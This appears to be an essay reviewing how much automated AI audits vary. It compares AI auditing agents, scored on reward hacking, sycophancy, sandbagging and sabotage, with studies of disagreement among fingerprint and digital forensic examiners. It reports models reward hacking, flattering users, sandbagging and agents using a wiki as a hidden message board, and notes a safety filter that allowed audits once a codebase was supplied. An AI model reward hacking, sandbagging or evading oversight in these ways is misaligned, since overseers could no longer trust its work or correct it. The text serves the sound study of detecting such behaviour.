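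A predictor agent then judged whether a given edit would change a behaviour. It could read the original conversation and, in some conditions, also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings did not change it. The tools did influence the predictions, but misleading or uninformative outputs offset the helpful ones. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's outputs described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

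Prediction is a narrower task than auditing because the predictor is given a specific hypothesis to judge and doesn't have to come up with one. A tool could therefore help an auditor decide where to look without improving predictions. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about gains measured only on models with planted behaviours.

### Changing the model that audits

Changing the AI model inside an auditing agent allows a direct comparison of the variance between auditors and the variance across repeated runs of the same auditor. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) did this with Petri, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 to audit Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each auditor ran 20 times in each condition, and a panel of three AI judges scored how strongly the behaviour appeared from 1 to 10.

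Two of the behaviours were reward hacking and sycophancy. Reward hacking here meant using illegitimate workarounds on impossible coding tasks, and sycophancy meant supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user. The table gives the average scores when the auditors had no extra material. The last column is a rough estimate of how much of the total variance came from the choice of auditor.

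| Audited model and behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor | Share due to auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, reward hacking | 1.70 | 4.78 | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reward hacking | 1.68 | 3.85 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, sycophancy | 5.70 | 7.40 | 15% |
| Grok 4.5, sycophancy | 3.35 | 2.35 | 7% |

The estimates come from the 95% intervals that Slater and colleagues give for each average. In the first row, Grok's interval is 3.65 to 5.90. With 20 runs, this implies a standard deviation of about 2.57 between single runs, and the same calculation gives 1.77 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average within-auditor variance is therefore (2.57² + 1.77²) / 2 ≈ 4.9. The two auditors' averages are each 1.54 from their midpoint, so the between-auditor variance is 1.54² ≈ 2.4, about a third of the total.

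Even where the choice of auditor mattered most, about two thirds of the variance came from differences between runs by the same auditor. Two auditors are too few to show how much AI auditors vary in general, but these figures suggest that comparing single runs by two auditors is a poor way to tell which tends to score higher.

Grok produced higher scores in three cases and a lower one in the fourth, so neither auditor was consistently stricter. A higher score is also not necessarily more accurate. The auditor in Petri invents the situation as well as investigating it, so a high score may reflect a weakness in the audited model or unusual pressure from the auditor. These models had no planted behaviour to check the scores against.

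Safeguards can prevent some comparisons. When GPT-5.6 Sol was used to test whether models would follow harmful instructions, its provider's filters blocked the audits as a possible cybersecurity risk. The filters allowed the audits only when the auditor also had an example codebase to work from.

Different models can agree completely when the evidence is plain. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that three AI auditors, each from a different company, checked 40 records of AI agents' work for cheating. All 120 verdicts were "clean". The same auditors also examined five records of known cheating and caught it every time. These results are good evidence against the worry that prompted the check, that a Claude auditor might favour Claude agents. But the five known cases came from a pilot study, and the auditors' instructions listed four kinds of cheating based on those found in that study.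 The auditors had therefore been told what to look for, unlike most auditors of a new model.

The rule for what counts as a finding can reverse a comparison between auditors. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), AI auditors read code eight times, and a defect counted as caught if any reading flagged it. When only findings serious enough to block the code counted, the standard auditor caught 30.0% of 110 defects and a stronger model caught 3.6%. When any finding counted, the standard auditor caught 34.5% and the stronger model 59.1%. The stronger model flagged more defects but rated fewer of them as serious. Under the looser rule, it also flagged 34.0% of correct code, compared with 19.3% for the standard auditor.

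Sampling may also have contributed to this difference. The stronger model ran at temperature zero, where a model always chooses the most likely next word fragment. Repeated readings can then differ much less, which makes the results more consistent but leaves less to gain from reading again. The comparison changed both the model and the sampling, so it cannot separate their effects.

Auditors can also differ in how much evidence they need before they draw a conclusion. In *how good are slop vestigators* (September 2026), twelve AI models investigated the logs of a real incident in which AI agents, including OpenAI's, had used an obscure wiki as a message board. OpenAI's models were much less likely than the others to attribute the agents to an AI company. They were on average just as reluctant when the researchers edited the logs to point to Anthropic, so they seem to consistently require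 more evidence rather than to be protecting OpenAI. However, a commenter suggested that they might have recognised the writing style of other OpenAI models despite the edits.

### Changing the briefing and the time limit

Slater and colleagues also varied what they gave the auditors before the audit. Some auditors got an open-source codebase to use as inspiration for realistic scenarios. Others got transcripts of the audited model taking a benchmark for a similar behaviour, together with the benchmark's abstract. The average scores for reward hacking changed a great deal:

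| Auditor and audited model | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing itself | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

When the auditors had no extra material, one found a moderate amount of reward hacking in Grok 4.5 and the other found almost none. When they had the codebase, both found almost none. When they had the transcripts and abstract, both elicited a lot. The material they received therefore affected the reward hacking results more than the choice of auditor did.

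The transcripts seem to have contributed little. In a follow-up experiment, auditors given only the abstract produced most of the increase. The abstract explains how impossible tests can reveal cheating, so it may have helped the auditors decide what to set up. The increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues used another team's description of reward hacking, but a collection of codebases still lowered the scores in three of four pairings. Neither effect was statistically significant when they scored these audits with the other team's yes-or-no grader.

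The reason the codebase lowered the scores is unclear. It may have limited the auditor to a less revealing scenario, which would have made the auditor worse at finding a problem. Or it may have made the scenario more realistic, which led the audited model to behave better. In that case, the lower scores may be closer to how the model would behave in real use.

Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect of either kind of material on sycophancy or harmful compliance, but opposite effects on different models cancel in an overall test. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, for example, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 5.70 to 4.10 and raised Grok's from 3.35 to 5.00. Some of the individual differences are probably luck, because there were many comparisons and only 20 runs per condition. Slater and colleagues recommend piloting several auditor models before relying on results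 from Petri.

More information can help one auditor without helping a group much. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested AI auditors that look for faults in benchmarks. With summaries of how an agent had tackled the tasks, Gemini 3.0 Flash exactly identified 66.7% of known faults, up from 45.8%. Other models gained little, and some did slightly worse. The share identified by at least one of five models rose only from 83.3% to 87.5%, or one more fault, because other models had already found most of what Gemini gained.

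Extra time has similarly uneven effects. In the investigation of the wiki incident, *how good are slop vestigators* compared limits of ten minutes, thirty minutes and two hours, with three runs per model at each limit, and scored the AI reports against one written by people. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 29% at ten minutes to 38.8% at thirty minutes and 48.6% at two hours. GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 did worse with two hours than with thirty minutes, though with only three runs each this could easily be luck.

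GPT-6 Astra also lost points because it left some of what it had found out of its reports. When the researchers allowed it 5,000 words instead of 3,000, its coverage of the human findings rose by 6 percentage points, the largest gain of any model they tested this way. A reader comparing two short reports could mistake a difference in what the auditors chose to include for a difference in what they had found.

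### Whether AI auditors can stand in for people

Anthropic described its agents as consistent, replicable proxies for human auditors. However, while some of the agents' failures resemble those of people, others do not, such as losing track of their own progress in a long investigation. Anthropic said these differences make the agents less valid as proxies and limit what their results show about which tools would help people. For example, if an agent never opens a tool, its results show little about how well the tool would work for a person who used it.

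At the end of 2025, Taylor and colleagues still judged that auditing agents had severe limitations and that people were better at detecting sandbagging. For the January 2026 saboteur test, Treutlein and colleagues paired an automated auditing agent with a human.

In a November 2026 comparison, Shenoy and colleagues had people and AI models search the same records of AI safety research for planted flaws. The people had 90 minutes and AI assistance, and they could run experiments, which the AI auditors could not. With half credit for a partial diagnosis, people identified 21.9% of the flaws on average, GPT-5.6 Sol 31.8%, GPT-6 Astra 32.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 37.1%. The best models probably did better than people, although the statistical uncertainty is large enough that the true difference could be zero. Weaker models scored about the same as people or worse.

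Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that no human auditor had found even in part. Claude Fable 5.1 produced two reports using different procedures, and taking the better diagnosis of each flaw from the two raised its score from 37.1% to 45.5%. This assumes that somebody can tell which diagnosis is right.

A strong AI auditor may therefore be a good replacement for a person at catching problems but a poor model of how people's results vary. Rerunning one agent measures how much its results vary by chance. It cannot show how much human auditors differ in experience, patience or willingness to raise an alarm, because none of these changes between runs. Swapping one AI model for another introduces lasting differences, but there is no reason to expect GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 to differ as much as two people would. Measuring how much people differ requires giving several of them the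 same material.

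## Forensic examiners given the same evidence

Forensic scientists have measured how much examiners differ by giving many of them the same evidence, usually in a black-box test. Examiners use whatever procedure they like to judge samples whose true source the researchers know, and the researchers score only the answers. The test shows how often examiners are right and how often they agree, but not how they reached their answers.

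The best data on repeatability come from fingerprint examiners, who have the narrow task of comparing two prints and saying whether the same finger left both. Digital forensic examiners, who search phones and computers for traces of a crime, do work much closer to a model audit, because they have to decide where to look in a large body of material, usually without a fixed list of questions. But researchers have tested them much less.

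### The same prints seven months later

In the first round of the research by Ulery and colleagues, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of fingerprints. Each pair had one print of the kind found at crime scenes and one cleaner print from a known person. The pairs were deliberately difficult. For those from different fingers, searches of an FBI database covering more than 58 million people supplied close look-alikes.

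In the retest, 72 of the examiners each judged 25 pairs they had judged before. They repeated 89.1% of their identifications (same finger) and 90.1% of their exclusions (different fingers). Most of the changed answers became "inconclusive", and few became the opposite verdict.

Examiners had also rated how difficult each comparison was. The table gives the chance that an examiner repeated an answer in the retest, and the chance that another examiner gave the same answer in the first round.

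| Original answer | Same examiner again | Another examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Identification, easy or medium | 92% | 85% |
| Identification, difficult | 69% | 55% |
| Exclusion, easy or medium | 88% | 77% |
| Exclusion, difficult | 70% | 50% |

Examiners who had identified a match on a pair they rated difficult failed to do so again nearly a third of the time. They therefore had a fair idea of which of their answers were unreliable, and a laboratory could use these ratings to decide what to recheck.

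The gap between the two columns reflects lasting differences between examiners. On pairs of prints from different fingers, examiners disagreed with themselves about 70% as often as they disagreed with each other. Each rate of disagreement is twice the corresponding variance, so about 70% of the variance on these pairs came from examiners' own inconsistency and only about 30% from lasting differences between them.

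Little of this inconsistency came from forgetting or from learning on the job. Before comparing two prints, examiners had to say whether the crime-scene print was good enough to support an identification. When they saw the same print again within the first round, typically after a week, they gave the same answer 92.2% of the time. After seven months, they gave the same answer 89.7% of the time.

The inconsistency was also concentrated on pairs that examiners had disagreed about. Examiners had been unanimous about whether to make an identification on 257 of the 389 matching pairs in the retest, and someone changed their mind on only two of these, compared with 44 of the other 132. An overall agreement rate therefore depends heavily on how many borderline cases the organisers include.

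Examiners made six false identifications in the first round, each on a different pair. The researchers could retest four of these cases, and the examiner did not repeat the mistake in any of them. But examiners repeated 30.1% of their false exclusions, where an examiner rules out a true match, and another examiner would have made the same mistake an estimated 19% of the time. If examiners made these mistakes independently, that 19% would be about 8.8%, the group's ordinary rate of false exclusions on matching pairs.

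A colleague who didn't know the first answer would catch about 81% of false exclusions, while the original examiner would catch about 70% on a second look. One reason is that some examiners make far more false exclusions than others, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be more accurate than the person who made the mistake. Difficulty ratings did not predict which false exclusions an examiner would repeat.

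### What examiners notice

To find out where examiners begin to disagree, researchers have to study the steps that lead to their conclusions. *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2016) describes a test in which 170 examiners marked the details they were relying on, mostly minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. Each examiner worked on 22 pairs of prints from a pool of 320, so about 12 examiners marked each crime-scene print.

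Half of the markups contained at least one point that nobody else had marked, and 15% of the markups contained 59% of these points. Examiners also disagreed about where the ridges were clear. Two randomly chosen examiners had only a 65% chance of giving the same answer about a randomly chosen spot.

Of the 640 points that only one examiner failed to mark, 610 lay in areas that examiners generally considered clear. When 11 people mark a point in a clear area and the twelfth does not, the twelfth has probably overlooked it or not bothered with it. Poor image quality can explain why examiners add doubtful points, but it can't explain most of these omissions.

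Differences in judgement can lead to differences in marking, as well as result from them. Examiners who thought a print good enough for an identification marked more points than those who did not, even after Ulery and colleagues allowed for how many people had marked each point. Seeing more detail may have persuaded them that the print was usable, but an examiner who has already decided that a print is useless has little reason to mark it carefully.

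The measured agreement also depended partly on software. Two examiners rarely click on the same pixel, so a program treated marks within a set radius of each other as the same point. A larger radius raised the measured agreement. Anyone comparing model audits has to make a similar decision about whether "flattery" in one report and "reluctance to correct the user" in another are one shared finding or two separate ones. A more lenient grader will find more agreement.

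Each examiner marked each print only once, but in an earlier experiment cited in the 2012 retest, an examiner's count of points changed from one test to the next. At least some of the variation therefore comes from the same examiner counting differently at different times.

### Where each examiner draws the line

Two examiners can see exactly the same thing and still report different results. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, explains this with a model from signal detection theory, which deals with decisions made on noisy evidence. In this model, each pair of prints gives the examiner an impression of similarity that falls somewhere on a scale. An examiner has two thresholds on that scale, and reports an identification above the upper one, an exclusion below the lower one and "inconclusive" in between.

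Thompson fitted the model to data from the first-round fingerprint study, which he still regarded in 2023 as the most extensive black-box study of examiners' accuracy. On the resulting scale, pairs from different fingers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and pairs from the same finger average 3.52 with a standard deviation of 1.54. The exclusion threshold is 1.21 and the identification threshold is 2.97.

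Suppose two examiners perceive every pair identically, but one has an identification threshold of 2.97 and the other 2.75. If both perceive a pair as 2.85, the stricter examiner reports "inconclusive" and the more lenient one reports an identification. With Thompson's fitted values, they would give different answers on about 5% of same-finger pairs. The more lenient examiner would also make about 3 false identifications per 1,000 different-finger pairs, compared with 1.5 for the stricter one.

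The threshold also affects how strong an identification is as evidence. Thompson calculates that at a threshold of 2.97, an identification is about 500 times more likely when the prints come from the same finger than when they do not. At 2.75 the ratio is about 250, and at 2 it is below 40, but reports use the same word, "identification", in all three cases.

Aggadi and colleagues looked for personal thresholds directly by revealing a crime-scene print in 13 steps and asking examiners for a verdict at each one. On one print, six of the 56 examiners never made an identification, even after seeing all of it, while one made an identification from the smallest fragment onwards. Examiners who made more identifications in one part of the experiment also tended to make more in the others, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.45. Some of the difference between examiners therefore comes from a lasting trait,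 whether temperament or skill.

Stress and the wish for definite answers explained little of the variation in the number of identifications, about 7% and 10% respectively (correlations of 0.27 and 0.31). The correlation with stress was barely statistically significant, and Aggadi and colleagues did not correct for testing several correlations.

Examiners have more opportunities to disagree when they can give an intermediate answer. In the 2012 retest, they could rate a crime-scene print as good enough for identification, good enough only for exclusion, or useless. They repeated 93% of the top ratings and 85% of the bottom ones, but only 55% of the middle ones. Only 1% of all ratings changed from top to bottom or from bottom to top. If model auditors grade their findings as low, medium or high in severity, they will probably agree less often than if they only say whether there is a problem,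 even though their views of the model differ no more.

Thresholds may also shift with what examiners hear about a case. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing of a confession or an alibi. For comparison, examiners in the retest changed 10% to 14% of their answers without hearing any such information.

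### Fifty-three searches of one computer

Fingerprint examiners know which two images to compare. In 2021, Nina Sunde of the Norwegian Police University College and Itiel Dror published an experiment in which digital forensic examiners had to search for the relevant evidence. It examined digital forensics using Dror's distinction between what experts observe and what they conclude. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*, 53 examiners from eight countries investigated a leak of confidential information by analysing the same copy of a work computer, with its documents, e-mails, chats and browsing history.

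The file was small by the standards of real cases. The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court* reports that it was 3 gigabytes, that the examiners had four to five hours, and that most of them were Norwegian.

Sunde and Dror compared the searches using 11 traces they chose from the file. Some, such as the contents of e-mails, were easy to find. Others required closer examination, but none was complex. No examiner found all 11. About two thirds found between five and eight, and 26% found four or fewer.

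Examiners also received different background stories. One group heard that the suspect had confessed. A second heard that the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage conflict, which was more ambiguous. A third heard information that pointed to innocence, and a control group received only the basic scenario. The innocence group found the fewest traces and the wage-conflict group found the most. The confession group found about as many as the control group.

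The confession did not have the largest effect, which is odd if suspicion simply makes people search harder. Perhaps examiners who knew of a confession felt less need to keep looking. The groups were also small, at about 13 people each if Sunde and Dror divided the examiners evenly, so a repeat of the study may not put the groups in the same order.

Sunde and Dror described the guilt groups as biased towards finding more evidence. However, all 11 traces were in the file, so an examiner who found more of them had searched more thoroughly. The number of traces found does not show whether a suggestion of guilt also led examiners to see incriminating meaning in harmless files, which would be the more worrying kind of bias.

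Disagreement among examiners who had heard the same story matters more for model audits than the effect of the stories themselves. Sunde and Dror measured consistency within each group with a coefficient for which 0.80 or more counts as strong and anything below 0.667 as inadequate. The highest result was 0.51, for what the confession group observed. The innocence group reached 0.44. Examiners with the same file, story and time limit therefore found substantially different sets of traces.

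Each examiner searched the file only once, so nobody knows how much of the difference in their findings was luck. The fingerprint results make it plausible that a good part of it was, but lasting habits can affect a search more than a fingerprint comparison. An examiner who always starts with e-mail will keep finding different things from one who always starts with deleted files.

The sample and the realism of the task are both open to fair criticism. The 53 participants came mostly from one country and do not represent the whole profession. In the Forensic Focus interview *Researcher Nina Sunde on Reducing Bias in Digital Forensic Analysis*, Sunde calls the sample small and says that recruiting was very demanding: 12 of the 65 examiners who agreed to take part did not finish. In a real case, an examiner might have more than five hours and could ask the investigators what they needed.

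In a real case, a colleague might also check the examiner's work. However, when Bauge, Ryser and colleagues (2025) surveyed 113 practitioners and managers in Norway and the UK for *Evaluating the scope of peer review in digital Forensics*, they found that reviewers tended to read the report without verifying the results behind it. Such a reviewer can notice a badly supported conclusion but not an e-mail that the examiner never opened.

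Poor records make such gaps harder to find later. *Reliability assessment of digital forensic investigations* (2022) examined 21 randomly chosen Norwegian criminal cases and found none in which the documentation let anyone trace what the examiner had done with each item. If two examiners had reached different results in one of these cases, nobody could have determined whether they had looked in different places or interpreted the same files differently. Model auditors can easily avoid this problem, because a computer can log every message they send to the model and every reply.

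Many of Sunde's participants said they had used explicit hypotheses to stay objective, but most had kept these in their heads. Sunde takes the results as a sign that thinking about hypotheses is not enough to prevent bias, and recommends writing them down. The recommendation is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, because examiners were not randomly assigned to write down their hypotheses or not.

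Sunde is also wary of withholding background information as a remedy. An examiner searching a whole computer needs some idea of the case to know where to start, whereas a fingerprint examiner can work without knowing about a confession. Examiners also pick up context from the files as they read them. Both points apply to model auditors, who need a reason to try one topic before another and form impressions from the first few replies.

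### Set questions about a phone and a hard drive

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a larger test with set questions instead of an open search, reported in *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* (Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues, 2022). Volunteers could examine a copy of a phone from an invented murder case, a copy of a hard drive from an invented theft of trade secrets, or both. Each came with 24 multiple-choice questions and was estimated to take two hours. Participants chose their own tools and could skip any question.

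Seventy-seven people returned answers for the phone and 102 for the hard drive. Nobody answered every question correctly in either test. Scores ranged from 10 to 23 on the phone, with an average of 19, and from 12 to 23 on the hard drive, with an average of 18.5. Guttman and colleagues had expected a narrower range.

Some of this range is luck, and the published results allow a rough estimate of how much. Suppose all participants were equally able, so that each one's chance of getting a question right was the share of the whole group that did. If the answers were also independent, the standard deviation would be about 1.7 for phone scores and 1.6 for hard-drive scores. The actual figures were 2.8 and 2.3. Luck on separate questions would therefore account for roughly 36% of the variance in phone scores and 47% of the variance in hard-drive scores.

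The rest must come from something that affected several answers by the same person. Skill is the natural candidate, but it could also be the choice of software, the time spent, or related questions that depended on finding the same file. Because a total over 24 questions averages out much of the luck, lasting differences between people would explain much less of who got any single question right than of the differences in total scores.

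It was hard to predict which examiners would do well. Guttman and colleagues compared scores by laboratory type, accreditation, education, experience, court testimony and recent proficiency tests, and concluded that only completing a certification programme was associated with better scores. Even this is weak evidence, because 92% of the phone participants and 96% of the hard-drive participants had a certificate, which left about six people in the phone group and four in the hard-drive group without one.

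Experience made little difference. Participants with more than ten years in the job averaged 19.8 on the phone and 18.7 on the hard drive, less than one question above the overall average in each case. Participants reported their own experience, and most people who registered never sent in answers, so the study could have missed a real effect. Still, these results give employers little reason to choose auditors by years of experience.

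Shared tools led examiners to the same wrong answer. One question asked whether the hard drive contained any Korean word-processor documents. The drive held a reference file that computers use to recognise file types, and most commercial forensic tools misidentified it as a Korean document. Only 30% of participants answered correctly, and more than half got it wrong. A second examiner using the same software would probably have confirmed the first one's mistake.

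The people who set the questions did not always know which ones were hard. Three practitioners rated a question about a deleted search term as basic, but only 25% of participants answered it correctly. Participants did not reliably judge their own limits either. On the hardest hard-drive question, about how often a program had been in use, 79% answered incorrectly and only 9% skipped it, even though skipping carried no penalty.

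The NIST questions told participants what to look for, so the scores probably overstate how much participants would find in an unguided search. On average, participants answered nearly 80% of the questions correctly, whereas most of Sunde and Dror's examiners found between 45% and 73% of the traces. The size of the gap means little, because the two tests used different material and multiple choice allows guessing. But its direction is consistent with deciding where to look being a large part of the difficulty.

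### From evidence files to models

Forensic examiners who open the same e-mail on a hard drive all read the same text, but a model may answer the same question differently each time, so auditors face an extra source of variation. However, a trace on a hard drive usually sits in one place, while a habit such as constant flattery may appear in almost any conversation. The search for traces is therefore most like an audit for behaviours with a narrow trigger. Auditors would probably find behaviours that a model shows everywhere more consistently than examiners find traces.

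Fingerprint examiners repeated their own conclusions about 90% of the time, but they had trained for exactly that task and chose among a few standard answers to a question somebody else had set. The figure therefore should not serve as an estimate for model audits. It is more relevant to the last step of an audit, when an auditor must decide whether a suspicious transcript justifies a warning. If two auditors disagree about a borderline transcript, either of them may well judge it differently a few months later.

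The balance between false alarms and missed detections in fingerprint work does not carry over to AI auditing. In the first round of the fingerprint research, examiners wrongly matched prints in 0.1% of comparisons between different fingers but wrongly excluded 7.5% of true matches, which fits a profession that fears accusing the wrong person. The team in the sandbagging game, by contrast, at first suspected all three benign models. How readily an auditor raises an alarm depends on the consequences of each kind of error, and the people who commission the audit partly decide those consequences.

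Sunde and Dror's design would be easy to adapt to AI audits. Most auditing games use a model with a single planted behaviour, so each audit shows little more than whether the auditor found it. Sunde and Dror scored each examiner on 11 traces in one file and could see which ones each had missed. Developers could learn more from each audit by planting several behaviours in one model, some obvious and some that only a particular question would reveal. They would first have to check that training the model in one behaviour did not weaken or expose another.

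## Experiments on early hypotheses and background information

In Sunde and Dror's experiment, examiners who had heard different stories about a suspect found different numbers of traces in the same file. A starting idea can lead auditors to test only cases that would confirm it, stop looking once they have found something, or interpret ambiguous evidence in light of what they already believe. These three effects are easy to confuse, but a remedy for one may not reduce the others.

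### Testing only cases that fit

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. He told them whether each set followed the rule, which was only that the numbers must increase. A student who guessed that the numbers had to go up by two might propose 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. Only six students named the right rule on their first attempt.

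A student who guessed that the numbers had to go up by two, when they only had to increase, could not discover the mistake by proposing 8, 10, 12, because every set that goes up by two also increases. The student had to try numbers that broke the guess, such as 1, 2, 50. But testing sets that fit the guess can work well when the guess is too broad. Someone who thinks any three even numbers will do might try 8, 4, 2 and learn that the guess is wrong.

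Suppose a model flatters users about any work they share. One auditor suspects that it flatters poetry in particular and submits ten poems, while another suspects the same of business plans and submits ten of those. Both see flattery every time and confidently report different problems. More tests of the same kind would make each auditor more confident, but their reports would still differ. By contrast, an auditor who thinks a model flatters everyone, when it flatters only Anthropic's staff, will probably discover the mistake in the first ordinary conversation.

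Some of the AuditBench agents mistook growing enthusiasm for sycophancy. A long conversation about the user's own work would produce praise under either explanation, so it could not have revealed the mistake. A long conversation in which the user shared no work and no opinions would have been a better test.

Auditors have a harder task than Wason's students in one respect, because Wason's answers were always correct, whereas a language model may show a habit in one reply and not in the next. One reply without the habit therefore doesn't refute a guess, and an auditor who is attached to the guess can reasonably test it again, perhaps too many times.

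### Stopping after a first find

Radiologists who have found one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss another. They call this "satisfaction of search" because the original explanation was that the first find satisfies the searcher, who then stops too early. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke et al., 2021) reports that such misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of radiological error.

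In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by hiding semi-transparent faces in pictures of forests. Each picture came in three versions, with an easy-to-see face, a hard-to-see face or both, and participants saw only one version of each. Sixty people without medical training had 30 minutes to search 60 pictures. They found the hard face 58% of the time when it was alone and 48% when an easy face was also present. Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version of the experiment, and their rate fell from 69% to 50%.

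The untrained participants did stop searching earlier after finding a face. When they missed a hard face that was alone, they had searched for 16.5 seconds on average. When they found the easy face but missed the hard one, they had searched for only 12.8 seconds, not counting the time they spent reporting the easy one.

People also differed greatly in how long they kept looking. After finding the only face in a picture, participants kept searching for an average of 2.4 to 21.2 seconds each. Those who searched longer found more of the hard faces in the two-face pictures, with a correlation of 0.54, so search time accounts for about 29% of the variance between people in that score. Patient people may also search more carefully, so hasty searchers might not do as well even if made to continue. But the correlation suggests that when people stop is partly a lasting trait, which would add to the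 variance between auditors.

Early stopping only partly explains why people miss a second target after finding the first. In an early study that Adamo and colleagues describe, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, and still missed more. A first find may prime people to look for similar things. In a simulated baggage check, people missed the second forbidden item less often when it resembled the first. The first find may also take up attention and memory that the searcher needs to find the second.

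If auditors behave the same way, chance differences early in an audit could lead to very different reports. An auditor who finds flattery first may look for other kinds of flattery, while one who first finds a lie may look for more deception. This does the most harm when the first finding is a false alarm or a harmless quirk, because the auditor may then stop before finding the real problem. Games with a single planted behaviour cannot properly measure this effect.

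In one experiment, researchers ended the search as soon as a person found one target, then later showed the same display with that target removed. People found the remaining target as often as when it had been alone from the start. A developer cannot easily remove a known habit from a model, but a possible remedy is to ask a fresh auditor to look for anything else. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) also advises radiologists to survey the whole image before studying the first finding, though this advice does not come from a trial.

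### Reading evidence in the light of a story

In 2006, Itiel Dror and David Charlton published an experiment in which information about a confession or an alibi led fingerprint examiners to change 17% of their earlier judgements. They tested only six examiners, and the 17% is 4 judgements out of 24. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 37%, so the true rate may be no higher than the rate among Ulery's examiners, who were given no such information. The experiment showed that the question deserved study, but it was too small to give a good estimate of the size of the effect.

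In a companion study, Dror and colleagues showed each of five examiners a pair of fingerprints that the examiner had matched years earlier, and said it was the pair from a notorious FBI mistake. Four of the five no longer reported a match. The effect was large, but the sample was tiny, and the story was unusually strong because it implied that other experts had already got the answer wrong.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports a larger experiment from 2025 with 149 members of the public. Participants compared a photograph of a criminal with three faces that a computer had supposedly picked out as possible matches. All three faces belonged to other people, so any identification was wrong. In one task, each face came with a randomly assigned confidence score, and in the other, with a randomly assigned fact about the person's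 past.

| Information attached to the face | Average similarity rating, 1 to 7 | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Confidence score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Confidence score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the military | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The confidence scores changed how similar the faces looked to people but not whom they identified. The criminal record had only a small effect on the ratings, yet the man with the record received about half of all identifications. The information that affects what people say they see can therefore differ from the information that affects what they conclude. The cause is uncertain, though, because the first task used only white faces and the second used only black faces, while most participants were white.

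Being in prison at the time should have ruled a man out, but it did not reduce identifications. Participants may have noticed the word "prison" and missed the date. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on an attention check, so many of them were reading carelessly. Professionals would presumably read more carefully, but they could still be misled. In an earlier study, misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally.

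Natural ability may not protect people either. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) tested 195 people and found that those who were better at recognising faces were just as open to suggestion. But only one participant qualified as a "super-recogniser", the kind of person some police forces recruit to study camera footage.

Curley and colleagues also cite a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, which found 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines. This is good evidence that the effect extends beyond fingerprints. However, a count of studies does not measure the size of the effect, and small studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. Researchers have more often found strong effects when the evidence was ambiguous. A story influenced judgments of difficult fingerprints more than easy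 ones, and judgments of inconclusive lie-detector charts more than clear ones.

For model audits, this suggests that a briefing would have little effect on how auditors interpret a model's written statement that it intends to sabotage its developer. It would have more effect on how they interpret the repeated failed commands that made Yew look suspicious in the sandbagging game. An auditor who believes the model is hiding its ability may read those failures as deliberate, while one who believes it is weak may attribute them to incompetence.

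### Agreement that comes from a shared briefing

Background information can make investigators disagree if they read different stories, or make the same mistake if they read the same one. The results of the facial recognition experiment allow a rough calculation of both effects, assuming that the three faces were otherwise equally likely to be identified. Two participants who each identified someone would choose the same face about 38% of the time if both had read that the same man had a criminal record. If they had read it about different men, they would agree about 31% of the time. The shared story raises reproducibility by seven percentage points, but all of the extra agreement is on an innocent man.

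In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed independent expert confirmed the match. The Spanish police then matched the print to another man. The later examiners knew what the earlier ones had concluded, so the four opinions were much weaker evidence than they seemed.

A tool can influence people's judgments, as a colleague can. Fingerprint examiners often search a database that returns a list of candidates, with the most similar print at the top. When researchers secretly shuffled such lists, examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Similarly, auditors who all start from the highest-scoring transcripts of one automated tool may agree with each other because the tool influenced them in the same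 way.

Familiarity with a piece of work can also hide its faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* describes a test question that asked AI agents for all the genes whose activity differed significantly between two conditions. The official solution dropped two of the samples without the question mentioning this. All five AI models that checked the question flagged the missing samples as a serious flaw. Human experts had reviewed the question and had not marked it.

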